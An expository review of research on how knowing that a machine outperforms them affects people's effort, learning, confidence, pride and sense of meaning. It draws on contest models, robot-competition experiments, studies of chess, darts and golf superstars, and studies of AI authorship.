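# Motivation and effort when people know a machine outperforms them

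## How a better machine could change human effort

Chess and Go programs now beat every human player. In a growing number of other fields, including translation, programming and reading medical scans, people do work that they believe a machine can do better. Economists, psychologists and education researchers have begun to study whether these people try less, learn less or come to doubt themselves as a result. Here, "known superiority" means a person's belief, right or wrong, that a machine does the task better than they do. Belief matters because people decide how hard to work based on what they think the machine can do.

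Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes a hypothetical radiology trainee reading a scan on which an AI system has already highlighted a small spot. If the trainee also knows that the system finds more cancers than she does, she might study the whole scan before looking at the mark, or glance at the mark and agree. She might spend the evening reviewing old scans she misread, or decide that this isn't worth the time. She may also enjoy the work less or start looking at other specialties. These responses are separate, and knowing that the system is better could affect each one differently.

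### What researchers measure

Effort is what a person puts into a task. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they use measures such as time, output, the amount of information a person looks up, or willingness to continue. Experimental economists often use real-effort tasks, which are dull jobs that require attention, such as counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits. Output also depends on ability, so experimenters follow the same person over many rounds or compare whole groups. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) warn of a newer problem. People who take part online and unsupervised can hand most of these tasks to a language model at negligible cost, in which case their output measures access to a model rather than effort.

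Time is an imperfect measure of effort, since ten minutes of work can be strenuous or easy. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore used both a hidden timer and five questions from the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, about how demanding and hurried each task had felt.

Persistence means continuing with a hard task instead of skipping it or giving up. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a skip button measures it well, because anyone who skips has chosen not to try. Conlon (2026), in *Production with and by AI*, preregistered a plan to measure persistence by asking participants how much they would pay to keep designing a computer game rather than give up.

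Learning shows in what a person can do afterwards without the machine. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, test students on a new topic immediately after studying it and again about a week later, both times without AI. A better essay written with a chatbot doesn't show learning, because the student can produce it without learning anything. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice.

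Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do a given task well. The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the term in 1977, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their competence or confidence. Knowing that a machine is better doesn't have to lower self-efficacy. A runner who knows that a car is faster may still be sure of finishing a marathon. Intrinsic motivation is wanting to do a task for its own sake and not for pay or grades. Researchers usually measure it with enjoyment ratings, and some add a monetary measure, such as how much people would pay to keep something they have just made.

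### Five ways to change the return to effort

In the basic economic model, a person chooses the level of effort *e* that maximizes *B*(*e*) − *C*(*e*), where *B* is the total benefit of the effort and *C* is its total burden in tiredness, boredom and time lost for other things. Each further unit of effort usually adds a little less benefit and a little more burden than the one before. The best level of effort is where the next unit would add as much burden as benefit, so *B*′(*e*) = *C*′(*e*).

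In the model, a better machine therefore changes effort only if it changes the benefit or burden of an extra unit of effort. If scan-reading software cut every radiologist's salary by the same amount, however well they read scans, under the model they would have no reason to read less carefully. But total pay does affect whether people enter or stay in an occupation, so a trainee might leave radiology without having reduced their effort.

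A better machine can change the return to effort in five ways: by changing the odds of winning a prize, the need for one's own work, the future value of the skill, pride and enjoyment, and what a person can learn from the machine. Less need for one's own work pushes effort down, the chance to learn pushes it up, and the other three could do either.

A better machine can change a person's odds of winning a prize, and so how much effort is worth making. Suppose the two compete for a prize worth 100, and each unit of the person's effort costs 1. A common textbook assumption is that the person's chance of winning equals their effort divided by the sum of their effort and the machine's output *m*. Their best effort is then √(100*m*) − *m*, which is 21 against a machine with an output of 9, 25 against 25, 16 against 64, and 0 against 100. The best effort rises until the machine's output matches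 it, then falls. This fall is the discouragement effect, a drop in effort caused by facing a stronger competitor.

The effect of a better machine on effort depends largely on how the person's chance of winning is calculated. If the machine's score lowers that chance by a fixed amount, whatever the person does, an extra unit of effort still raises it by as much as before. Any discouragement must then have a psychological cause, such as an aversion to losing what the person had come to expect.

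A better machine can reduce the need for a person's own work. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who sets up a project, lets an AI system attempt it, and then spends time *t* reviewing the result. The review repairs a faulty result with probability 1 − exp(−*t*), so each further minute helps less than the last. A project fails only if the machine's result is faulty and the review doesn't repair it. The value of the first moments of review is therefore proportional to the machine's failure rate, which is 0.5 if the machine succeeds half the time, 0.1 if it succeeds in 90 percent of cases, and 0.01 if it succeeds in 99 percent.

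The worker in this model has a fixed number of hours and spends time saved on one project on the next, so effort per project can fall while total effort stays the same. If setting up a project takes one unit of time, and the same time spent on review would repair 63 percent of faults, the worker does best to stop reviewing altogether once the machine succeeds half the time. Doing this with scans would be reckless, because a missed tumour harms the patient, whereas the worker in the model loses only the reward when a project fails.

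Workers decide how carefully to check a machine's answers based on how accurate they believe it is. A trainee who thinks a program is right 99 percent of the time, when it is right only 90 percent of the time, will check as if one answer in a hundred were wrong instead of one in ten. This can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's answers without the checking that would have caught its errors. Even when workers' beliefs are accurate, employers have the separate problem of paying them to stay vigilant when they rarely find an error.

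A better machine can change effort by changing the future value of a skill. A trainee who spends an evening studying old scans benefits only in later years, when she uses what she learned. If she expects machines to read the scans by then, she has less reason to study. Yet Wu points out that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. If hospitals come to pay for that ability, her evening of study could be worth more than before. Whether this effect raises or lowers her effort therefore depends on what she expects future jobs to require.

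**Pride and enjoyment.** *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (Tran, Harper and Price, 2026) uses a theory from educational psychology that separates a person's expectation of success from the value of the task. That value includes enjoyment, the task's importance to the person's sense of who they are, and its usefulness for later goals. The theory weighs these against what the person gives up, including other uses of the time. A trainee who took pride in spotting what others missed could lose some of that pride when a program spots more. Another may be glad to leave the routine measurements to software and enjoy the remaining work. As for what the person gives up, an hour of work may feel longer when a program could do it in seconds, even if the person never opens the program.

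**Learning from the machine.** Contractor and Reyes model students who study a topic and write an essay on it. In their model, research effort is the product of three quantities: how easily effort comes to the student, how much the student gains from knowing more, and how much knowledge a unit of research yields. An AI tutor that explains hard passages increases the yield, so effort rises. If the same program also writes the essay, knowledge no longer improves the essay, so the student gains less from learning and puts less effort into both research and writing. Like an AI tutor, a chess or Go engine (a program that plays or analyses the game) can teach players who want to study, and it is a stronger teacher than any human.

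### Knowing, using and losing pay

The radiology trainee knows that the program is better, uses its marks, and may expect it to take over part of her future work. Any of these could change her effort, and studies often mix them, though they can occur separately. A chess player at a tournament knows that engines play better, but is not allowed to consult one and loses no prize money to one. In Contractor and Reyes's model, a student may sensibly hand an essay even to a program that writes worse than the student does, because the time saved is worth more than the lost quality.

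In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) try to isolate the effect of knowing that a machine performs better. Participants design three simple computer games with an AI coding agent, and a random two thirds also watch an AI system design a game with no human input, after either their first or their second game. Everyone uses the same agent, and buyers value each game separately against a plain version, so the machine's game doesn't reduce the payment for the participant's. Participants also predict the price of the machine's game before and after they see it, which shows whether watching changes their belief about who is better. The design's weakness is that participants may also pick up ideas from the machine's game, which would mix the effect of knowing it is better with the effect of learning from it.

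Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, avoid that problem. They show everyone the same three slogans for a public health campaign, tell some people that an AI system wrote them and others that a human professional did, and then invite everyone to contribute a slogan. Both groups have the same material to learn from, which makes the test cleaner. But people learn only who wrote the slogans, not whether the writer is better than they are, so the study tests how they respond to AI authorship, which is slightly different from how they respond to a machine they know is better.

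*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of using a machine. A random group gets an AI assistant for the first twelve of fifteen fraction problems, then loses it without warning. Everyone gets the same last three problems, without help. Pay does not depend on correct answers, so nobody loses money because of the assistant. In a second experiment, the comparison group also has a sidebar, showing solutions they have already seen, and loses it too, so losing a sidebar cannot by itself explain a difference between the groups.

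*Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a robot's output reduces a person's pay. A person and a robotic arm sit side by side and count the letter G in strings of text, for ten rounds of two minutes. If the person scores *h* and the robot scores *r*, the person wins a cash prize with probability (*h* − *r* + 50)/100 under one rule and (*h* + *r*)/100 under the other. Under both rules, each additional correct string raises the person's chance of winning by one percentage point. The person sees the same fast or slow robot in both cases, and the only difference is whether its score lowers or raises their expected earnings. The team ran the two rules as separate experiments with 60 people each, so comparing them assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike.

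The effect on effort also depends on which of three roles the machine plays, and one program can play all three for the same person in a single day. As a *rival*, it competes with the person for a prize, a customer or a job, and mainly changes the person's odds of winning. As a *helper*, it does part of the person's task or explains it, which changes how much their work is needed and what they can learn. Translators work with a helper in post-editing, where they correct a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. So do overseers, whose job is to check a machine's work and who can correct or stop it. As a *corrector*, the machine checks a decision the person has already made and may overturn it, as ball-tracking systems do to tennis umpires. A corrector could make people careless, since it will catch their mistakes, or more careful, since everyone will see them.

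### Reading effect sizes and study designs

Experiments record outcomes in different units, such as strings counted, test points or answers on a seven-point scale, so their results cannot be compared directly. To put them on a common scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely results vary across people. If test scores average 60 with an SD of 10, a treatment that raises the average to 62 has an effect of 0.2 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to the 58th percentile. An effect of 0.5 SD would move them to the 69th, and 0.8 SD to the 79th.

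A common rule of thumb calls these three sizes small, medium and large. The labels don't reflect what is at stake, so a small effect on missed cancers may matter more than a large one on enjoyment. The SD also depends on who took part, so the same two points look bigger when participants' scores are close together. When the cause comes in degrees, like the speed of a robot, a standardised effect usually means how many SDs the outcome changes when the cause increases by one SD. Every estimate has a margin of error, and a small study that detects no effect may have had too few people to detect one.

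Randomised experiments assign a treatment by chance, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else, and researchers can read a later difference between them as the treatment's effect. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers both laboratory experiments, which recruit participants and control conditions tightly, and field experiments in real workplaces. Laboratory experiments make it easier to separate the effect of knowing that a machine is better from the effect of using it, but they can show little about how working beside one for ten years affects a person.

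Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't is far weaker evidence, even within an experiment, because the two groups may already differ. In Contractor and Reyes's model, the students who delegate their essays care less about the knowledge, or more about their free time, even before AI is available.

Before-and-after studies compare the same people or the same field before and after a machine arrives. They can cover years of real work with real stakes, but their results also reflect whatever else changed at the time. A comparison group that the machine did not reach helps, if one exists. Professional Go has hardly any such group, because strong programs became available to everyone within a few years.

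Surveys and interviews record what people believe, feel and intend. That covers most of what there is to know about self-efficacy and enjoyment, but it is weaker evidence about causes. Tran and colleagues interviewed 13 engineering students about their programming course. They first showed each student a one-minute video of what AI can do, then asked how enjoyable the student found putting effort into assignments and whether AI had affected that. Such answers can reveal reasons that no experimenter thought to test. But the students had volunteered, perhaps because they held strong views on AI, and a student who blames AI for a loss of interest may have lost it for some other reason.

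## Competing for a prize against a stronger machine

When a person and a machine compete for the same prize, a better machine makes the person less likely to win. Experiments with a robot arm suggest that people also try slightly less against a better machine, and that this has more to do with the money at stake than with the robot's superiority.

### A robot arm as a rival

Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in which a robot's score counted against the person, reported in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*. Sixty people, almost all students at Cornell University, did a letter-counting task. For each string of 20 characters, they put a block in the bin marked with the number of Gs (3, 4 or 5) and clicked to submit. A right answer earned a point, and a wrong one blocked the submit button for ten seconds. The robot worked through its own strings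 and never made a mistake.

For each of the ten rounds, a computer drew the robot's speed at random so that the robot's final score would fall between 5 and 45. It also drew a prize between $0.10 and $3.80. Participants learned the robot's expected score before they started. A participant who matched the robot's score had an even chance of winning. A robotic voice read out the current chance of winning every five seconds. Participants could stop a round whenever they liked, and they returned the next day for the lottery that decided the prizes.

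Everyone faced both fast and slow robots, so the team could compare each person's scores across rounds. Each extra point for the robot lowered the person's score by 0.043 points on average. The standard error was 0.014, and an effect three times its standard error is unlikely to be chance. As the robot's score rose from 5 to 45, the person's score fell by about 1.7 points on an average of 20, or 8 percent. Few people gave up, and 537 of the 600 rounds ran the full two minutes. Against a fast robot, people mostly worked a little more slowly and didn't make detectably more mistakes.

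### Why poor odds could discourage people

The robot's speed does not change how much another correct string adds to the chance of winning, so someone who weighs only the money against the effort should ignore it. In *A Structural Analysis of Disappointment Aversion in a Real Effort Competition*, Gill and Prowse (2012) suggest that people might respond to it anyway because losing hurts more when they expected to win, and working harder raises that expectation.

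Let *v* be the prize, *p* the chance of winning and *C*(*e*) the burden of effort. A winner gets *v* and also enjoys a pleasant surprise, equal to the part of the prize they did not expect, (1 − *p*)*v*. A loser gets nothing and feels a disappointment equal to the part they did expect, *pv*. The model multiplies this disappointment by λ, a number above 1, because losses hurt more than equal gains please. The surprise comes with probability *p* and the disappointment with probability 1 − *p*, so the person's overall satisfaction is

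*U* = −*C*(*e*) + *pv* + *p*(1 − *p*)*v* − λ*p*(1 − *p*)*v*.

The last two terms combine into −(λ − 1)*p*(1 − *p*)*v*. This is a penalty for uncertainty, which is largest when the chance of winning is one half. One more point raises *p* by 0.01, so its benefit is

(*v*/100)[1 − (λ − 1)(1 − 2*p*)].

When the person's chance of winning is below even, another point brings them closer to a coin toss, which increases their exposure to disappointment and cancels part of the benefit. Once their chance is above even, the risk of disappointment shrinks with another point because winning becomes more certain.

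The table shows the result for a person who scores 20, plays for $2 and feels losses twice as strongly as gains (λ = 2). It includes the pay rule under which the robot's score helps the person, because the percentage chance of winning is the sum of the two scores.

| Pay rule | Robot's score | Chance of winning | Value in brackets | Benefit of one more point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's score counts against the person | 5 | 65% | 1.3 | 2.6 cents |
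| Robot's score counts against the person | 40 | 30% | 0.6 | 1.2 cents |
| Robot's score counts for the person | 5 | 25% | 0.5 | 1.0 cent |
| Robot's score counts for the person | 40 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.4 cents |

Without the extra weight on losses, the benefit would be 2 cents in every row. With that weight, a fast robot should discourage people whose odds it worsens and encourage those whose odds it improves. The predicted change in incentive is large, yet scores barely changed. Such weak responses are common in short laboratory tasks. Dreyfuss and colleagues cite earlier research in which a tenfold increase in pay per unit raised effort by less than 10 percent.

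### When the robot's score helps

Dreyfuss and colleagues tested the second prediction with another 60 students. When the robot's score counted in the person's favour, each extra robot point was associated with a rise of 0.023 points in the person's score. The standard error was 0.018, so the true effect could easily be zero. But the difference in this effect between the two pay rules was 0.066 points, with a standard error of 0.023, which is hard to attribute to chance.

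This comparison is the best evidence that knowing a machine is better does not by itself reduce effort. Participants noticed the robot's speed equally under both rules, and their rating of its competence rose by 0.48 SD for each SD increase in its score in either case. Effort fell only where the robot's success cost them money. The result also counts against the idea that people treat a rival's score as a target and give up when it looks out of reach, because the target was the same under both rules.

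The two groups differed in other ways. They took part about nine months apart, and one received $10 for attending while the other received course credit. The group that gained from the robot also scored higher on average (22.2 against 20.4) and rated its competence one point higher on a seven-point scale. The pay rule may have caused these gaps, or the groups may have differed from the start. The estimates of discouragement are more reliable than a comparison of averages would be, because they use changes in each person's score from round to round.

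The prize results are a bigger problem for the disappointment model, in which a larger prize should raise effort and make a fast robot more discouraging. Kshirsagar and colleagues detected neither effect. They suggest that the voice reading out the odds drew attention away from the money, or that people wanted to win regardless of the prize. When the team later pooled both experiments, effort did rise slightly with the prize, by about a third of a point per dollar, but a larger prize still did not make a fast robot more discouraging.

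A simpler explanation also fits both experiments. Perhaps people wrongly believe that effort counts for less when their odds are poor. That belief would make them slow down against a rival robot and speed up beside one that helps them, even if they did not fear disappointment. One participant wrote that against a fast robot "my efforts would have less gain", although every point was worth the same and everyone had taken a quiz on the rules. If this mistake is the cause, an employer might be able to correct it by explaining the pay rule more clearly.

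People also varied a great deal. When asked how they decided how hard to work against the rival robot, between 17 and 20 of the 60, depending on who classified the answers, said they tried harder when it was slow. Between 6 and 10 described the opposite. One wrote, "When I had the lowest chance of winning, I tried my hardest". Others said they always did their best, and about twice as many people said this when the robot's score helped them.

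The robot's speed affected people's confidence more than their effort. After each round, participants rated how confident they felt in their ability to do the task well. When they competed with the robot, this rating fell by 0.27 SD for each SD of robot score, or almost one point on the seven-point scale across the full range of robot scores. The effect hardly changed after accounting for the person's own score, so people felt less able beside a fast robot even when they had done just as well. When the robot's score helped them, the fall was only 0.08 SD. A shared reward therefore removed the loss of effort and most of the loss of confidence, which is relevant to deciding how to pay people who work beside machines, including overseers. The ratings were taken minutes apart and rose again when the next robot was slow, so they are weak evidence about lasting self-efficacy.

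### Human rivals and superstars

The robot experiments used the competition rule from an earlier study by Gill and Prowse, who paired 120 Oxford students. One student in each pair spent two minutes moving on-screen sliders to the midpoint. The other saw the first student's score and then did the same task. A high first score discouraged the second student, but only when the prize was at least £2. On average, each extra point the first student scored lowered the second student's score by about 0.045 points, almost exactly the same effect as a point scored by the robot.

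Gächter, Huang and Sefton (2018), in *Disappointment Aversion and Social Comparisons in a Real-Effort Competition*, repeated the experiment three times with 540 people in total and did not find the effect. In half of their groups of second movers, they replaced the human rival with a "given number", and this made no difference. They also estimated how much more heavily people weighed losses than gains. Four of the six estimates were negative, which would mean that gains counted for more.

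This failure weakens the disappointment model, but it is less damaging to the robot result than it looks. Students' scores on the slider task were fairly similar, with an SD of about 7 in Gill and Prowse's experiment and probably less in the repeats. The robot's scores had an SD of 15 because the researchers could set its speed. An effect of 0.04 points per point of the rival's score is much easier to detect when rivals' scores vary that much. Machines can outperform people by much more than people usually outperform one another, so a weak response to a rival's strength could matter more when the rival is a machine.

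Economists have studied what happens outside the laboratory when one competitor is far better than the rest. Jennifer Brown (2011) compared golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, including some he unexpectedly missed, and concluded that other players did worse when he took part. Connolly and Rendleman (2008), in *Dominance, Intimidation, and 'Choking' on the PGA Tour*, had examined an earlier version of her claim and found a difference of only 0.051 strokes per round. That is about a fifth of a stroke over a four-round tournament, too little to matter in practice. Later work also questioned whether Brown's result holds under other reasonable analyses of the data.

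Chess allows a closer look because engines can measure how far each move falls short of the best one. In *The Queen's Gambit*, Bilen and Matros (2023) analysed more than two million moves from elite tournaments between 1962 and 2019, including moves by five dominant players such as Bobby Fischer and Magnus Carlsen. Opponents made more mistakes than expected when they faced one of these superstars. Strong players create difficult positions, which cause mistakes however hard the opponent tries. To account for this, Bilen and Matros trained a neural network to rate each position's difficulty and compared games of similar difficulty. The effect remained, although such a rating may miss some of what makes a superstar hard to play.

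The games without the superstar are more informative. When the superstar was only slightly stronger than the rest, the other players made fewer mistakes against one another, and those ranked just below the superstar improved most. When the superstar was far ahead, the top players made more mistakes and lost more games. Bilen and Matros think that players try harder when they believe they could still win the tournament. In the common textbook model of a contest, effort is also highest when rivals are evenly matched, but those rivals face each other directly, whereas here the superstar affected games between other players.

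In darts, an opponent cannot interfere with a throw. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 matches from about 150 professional tournaments, using the partly random draw. The weaker player threw worse as the skill gap widened, even when the gap was moderate. The stronger player threw slightly better, although standard theory predicts that they would relax. A head start in the match improved the weaker player's throwing, especially against much stronger opponents, without harming the stronger player's. Like the change of pay rule in the robot experiments, the head start improved the weaker side's odds without changing the rival's ability, and in both cases the weaker side then did better.

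### Losing to a computer and doing better

The psychologists Nicolas Spatola and Alice Normand found that students were encouraged, not discouraged, when they believed a machine had outperformed them. Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test* describes how about 75 students took an intelligence test, supposedly against an artificial agent that was really a recorded video of a pulsating blob. After 24 pattern-completion puzzles, the researchers told one group that the agent had done better and another that it had done worse. They told a third group nothing about scores. The scores were invented, so the groups differed only in what they believed.

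In the next round of puzzles, the students who thought they were losing reached their correct answers fastest, though they did not solve more puzzles. They may have tried harder or concentrated better. The benefit appeared only among students who did not feel threatened by or uncomfortable with the agent. Those who felt threatened were also more likely to expect it to improve and pull further ahead. The researchers did not assign people to feel threatened, so these students may have responded badly for other reasons.

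Yaar and Erel (2025) also offered no prize in *Who's Better?*, but they got a different result. They asked 66 students to count symbols on ten cubes set out in a yard while a robot dog searched for other symbols. A hidden researcher steered the dog so that it finished before, with or after the student. Students whom the dog beat reported lower self-esteem and counted less accurately than those who beat it, but they took just as long. Their self-efficacy also seemed to fall, judging by how quickly they recognised words such as "difficulty". The results for accuracy and self-efficacy only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and with 22 students in each group they need repeating. Most of the outpaced students who talked about their feelings described stress or frustration, though four spoke positively, including one who mentioned "a motivation to win".

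The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A darts player who misses, a chess player who blunders and a student who miscounts symbols may be trying as hard as ever, or harder, but suffering from nerves. The student outpaced by the robot dog spent no less time on the task. The letter-counting experiments come closer to measuring effort, because speed on a dull, easy task depends mostly on how hard a person works. The loss in those experiments was small.

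Whether people think they can still catch up may explain more. The students in the intelligence test learned at the halfway point that they were behind, but they had another round to play and couldn't know how the computer would do in it. The people beside the robot arm knew before each round almost exactly what it would score. Chess players likewise improved when the superstar was within reach. If so, learning that a machine is ahead motivates people while the result seems open and discourages them once it seems settled. The threat students felt in the intelligence test may then partly be a belief that they couldn't catch up with the computer.

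The robot-arm data could provide a first check of whether people try hardest against a robot of about their own speed. Kshirsagar and colleagues fitted a straight line to the relation between the robot's score and the person's, which would hide such a peak in effort. If there is one, the average effect of 0.043 would understate how much a very fast robot discourages people. A proper test would vary how far ahead the machine is, whether people know its final score in advance, and whether they lose money to it. No experiment so far has varied all three.

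The experiments never tested a machine that was almost certain to win. Even the fastest robot arm scored only about twice as much as the average person, and a person facing it still had roughly a one in four chance of the prize. As a person's chance of winning falls toward zero, *p* approaches zero and the value in brackets approaches 2 − λ, so someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would get almost nothing from trying.

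## Confidence, pride and meaning after seeing a machine do better

Most people who know that a machine outperforms them are not competing with it for a prize. A designer, for example, may see an AI system produce better designs and still earn the same. In experiments on situations like this, participants show small losses of pride, confidence and meaning. Their effort falls less often, and mainly when it is optional.

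### Game designers who watched an AI

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with computer games, the machine was better, and participants came to realize it. The designers were 296 amateurs and 180 professional game developers, graphic designers and online content creators. For each game, they gave the coding agent three rounds of instructions and tested the result after each round. They then received whatever a buyer was willing to pay to play the game, up to a dollar.

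Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs', a gap of 0.31 SD. A separate group of 549 buyers, who also valued the professionals' games, offered 0.16 SD less for those than for the AI's. The AI did better even though it sent the coding agent only one message per game and never tested the result. The best human games did not beat the best AI games. Telling buyers who had made each game did not detectably change the AI's lead, so designers could not count on buyers paying more for human work.

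Before they saw the AI's work, amateur designers predicted that its game would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. They were wrong partly because they overestimated their own games. Amateurs expected 52 cents and got 37, while professionals expected 55 and got 35.

The forecasts reversed as soon as designers read the AI's idea, a short paragraph describing how it would change the game, and before they saw the game itself. Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI's strength may be producing many ideas easily. Its single message averaged 235 words, while over all three rounds amateurs wrote 60 words per game and professionals 89.

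The researchers compared the games each designer made before and after watching the AI. The random timing let them separate the effect of watching from the effect of practice. Buyers rated the games made after watching as more fun (by 0.21 SD), more creative (0.26 SD) and more polished (0.25 SD). The price they would pay rose by 0.11 SD, but this increase could be due to chance.

Although these games were better, the designers' pride fell by 0.14 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 45th percentile. They would also pay 0.13 SD less to have their game posted on a public website, but as much as before for a private link to it. Perhaps they still liked their games but were less keen to have strangers compare them with other games.

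Designers' enjoyment fell by 0.10 SD, which was not statistically significant. But the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.24 SD to a rise of 0.03 SD, so they may have lost as much enjoyment as pride.

The best measure of effort in this experiment is how much designers would pay to make the next game rather than skip it and give up its bonus. Amateurs offered 41 cents on average and professionals 46. This amount fell by 0.02 SD after designers watched the AI, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.15 SD. Designers became a little less proud of their games, but the experiment detected no drop in their willingness to design another one.

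Watching the AI also had no effect on the price the designers predicted for their next game, a rough measure of self-efficacy. They seem to have learned that the AI was better than they had thought without concluding that they were worse. They may instead have noticed their games improving but lost some confidence, so that the two effects cancelled out.

Conlon and Schwardmann call the evidence on pride suggestive. Its p-value was about 0.05, and they tested twelve outcomes, so one result of that strength could easily appear by chance. The improvement in the games may come from borrowed ideas rather than greater effort. The session took less than an hour, and years of such comparisons might do a professional more harm than a small loss of pride.

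Such losses would matter more if machines were best at the tasks people like most. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well, and used patents to estimate which tasks AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up. Workers associated the tasks AI could affect more with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the others more with relationships and in-person contact. The survey describes what AI could affect, so it doesn't show that anyone has lost enjoyment yet, but it suggests that game design is not an exception.

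### Losing to a machine or to a person

The game designers watched a machine do well but never lost to it directly. In *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*, the consultancy OwnYourAI summarizes a psychology experiment in which participants played a visual reasoning game against a supposed AI. The experimenters then showed them invented completion times, so that some believed they had won and others believed they had lost.

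After one defeat at the puzzle, the losers reported a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. They averaged 4.06, against 5.00 for the winners, a difference of 0.59 SD. The defeat also lowered their self-efficacy for this kind of task, which averaged 3.30 against the winners' 3.63, but not their general self-efficacy, the belief that they can cope with whatever comes up.

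*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* suggests that a weaker sense of agency might help explain why people often perform poorly when they supervise an automated system instead of controlling it directly. But supervising may feel quite different from losing a game, because a supervisor has handed over control while a player still makes every move. The game experiment also did not test whether the losers tried less afterwards.

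A bigger problem is that everyone in the game experiment faced a machine, so the experiment only compares winning with losing. Losing to a person might have lowered people's confidence just as much. OwnYourAI also doesn't report how many people took part, which makes it hard to judge how precise the results are.

*Psychological Reactions to Human Versus Robotic Job Replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) compared reactions to workers being replaced by robots and by other people. Participants tended to prefer that other workers be replaced by new employees rather than robots, but they preferred a robot when they considered losing their own job. They saw replacement by a robot as less of a threat to their self-worth, though more of a threat to their economic future.

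One explanation is that people judge their abilities mainly by comparing themselves with others like them. Unlike a robot, a colleague who does the job better shows that a person could have done it better. If so, knowing that a machine is superior should hurt confidence less than knowing that a colleague is. But people were largely responding to imagined job losses, and losing a job involves much more than learning that someone or something is better at it.

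The protection may also weaken as machines come to seem more like people. *emotionless competition at work*, from HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society, argues that people start to treat a superior system as a social rival and respond with envy or self-doubt, as they might to a colleague. This would fit the lower self-esteem of the students outpaced by a robot dog, but that experiment had no human rival for comparison.

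People can also protect their self-worth by changing what they care about. The psychologists Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro became interested in how people responded when a computer program beat the world's best Go players. Santoro told Stanford's business school that people often seemed defensive and turned the conversation to "what the AI couldn't yet do". Someone who decides that a skill was never very important can accept that a machine is better at it without feeling diminished. But they have less reason to practise it, so their effort could fall even if their confidence does not.

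### When people know only that an AI did the work

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) found that learning that an AI made something can make people more confident that they could do better. They showed people a joke, a drawing, a poem, a story or a cartoon caption, and said that either an AI or another survey participant had made the same piece of work. Confidence was higher among people who thought it came from an AI, by between 0.27 SD for the joke and 0.67 SD for the story.

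People who read a Robert Frost poem and thought an AI had written it rated their confidence that they could write a better one at 3.7 out of 7, compared with 2.9 among those who thought another participant had written it.

Reich and Teeny argue that people feel more capable by comparison because they see AI as less creative than humans. People who saw the AI label did rate the author's ability lower. The boost to confidence was also smaller for tasks based on facts, where people expect AI to be at least as good as a person. The boost appeared with both weak and strong captions, which suggests people relied on AI's general reputation as well as the work in front of them.

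The extra confidence did not make people better at the task. Participants thought their own captions were funnier after seeing a caption with an AI label, but three raters who didn't know which label each person had seen found no difference.

Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025. The game designers in the 2026 study started with a similarly low opinion of AI, but one paragraph from it changed their minds. As more people see AI do creative work well, the boost to confidence may disappear or turn into a loss. Familiarity with AI may not be enough to cause this, though. In the poem experiment, people who knew more about AI or had seen more of its work were not detectably less confident after reading the supposed AI poem.

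Nikolova and colleagues tested how an AI label affects the meaning people find in a task. In their experiment, 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people rated how meaningful they found the task, on a seven-point scale, before and after judging slogans labelled as the work of either AI software or a marketing professional.

The AI label lowered the meaning people found in the task by 0.09 points, or about 0.07 SD. This effect was small and statistically significant only when the researchers combined data from the two countries. It is consistent with the population surveys they review, in which people whose jobs are more exposed to AI report about the same job satisfaction as others.

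About 26 percent of participants went on to contribute their own slogan. The AI label reduced this share by 3.4 percentage points, a relative fall of about 13 percent. (Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, a summary by the same researchers, misprints the fall as an increase.) The fall was about 4.5 points in the Netherlands and about half a point in the United States. The American figure could be anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 5, so the two countries may not really differ.

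The label told people only who wrote the slogans, not how well AI writes them compared with people. Those who saw the AI label trusted the author's ability to write a good slogan less, by about 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and rated the slogans as slightly less creative and persuasive. A belief that AI is superior therefore can't easily explain why fewer of them contributed. They may have felt that nobody needed their ideas when software was already supplying some, or that a campaign written by software mattered less.

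*The New Social Image* comes closer to testing the effect of superiority, because it varied how competent the AI was. Fifty people read descriptions of someone working in a team with an AI. A highly competent AI that took the initiative could reduce the sense of ownership over the work and the meaning of the job. But the study was small and the jobs were imagined, and an AI that acts without being asked may take away a person's control as well as outperform them.

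Reich and Teeny also asked about effort, but their result was in the opposite direction. After reading a story, 23.5 percent of participants who thought an AI had written it said they wanted to write one, compared with 14.5 percent of those who thought a person had. Why would an AI label encourage people to write stories but discourage them from writing slogans?

The difference in the human comparison makes the results harder to explain. A marketing professional should be more intimidating than another survey participant, so replacing the professional with an AI should have encouraged people more. The purpose of the work is a more likely reason. People could write the story for their own enjoyment, whereas the slogan was for a campaign that already had three slogans. If so, an AI label discourages people mainly because their work seems unnecessary, not because they lose confidence.

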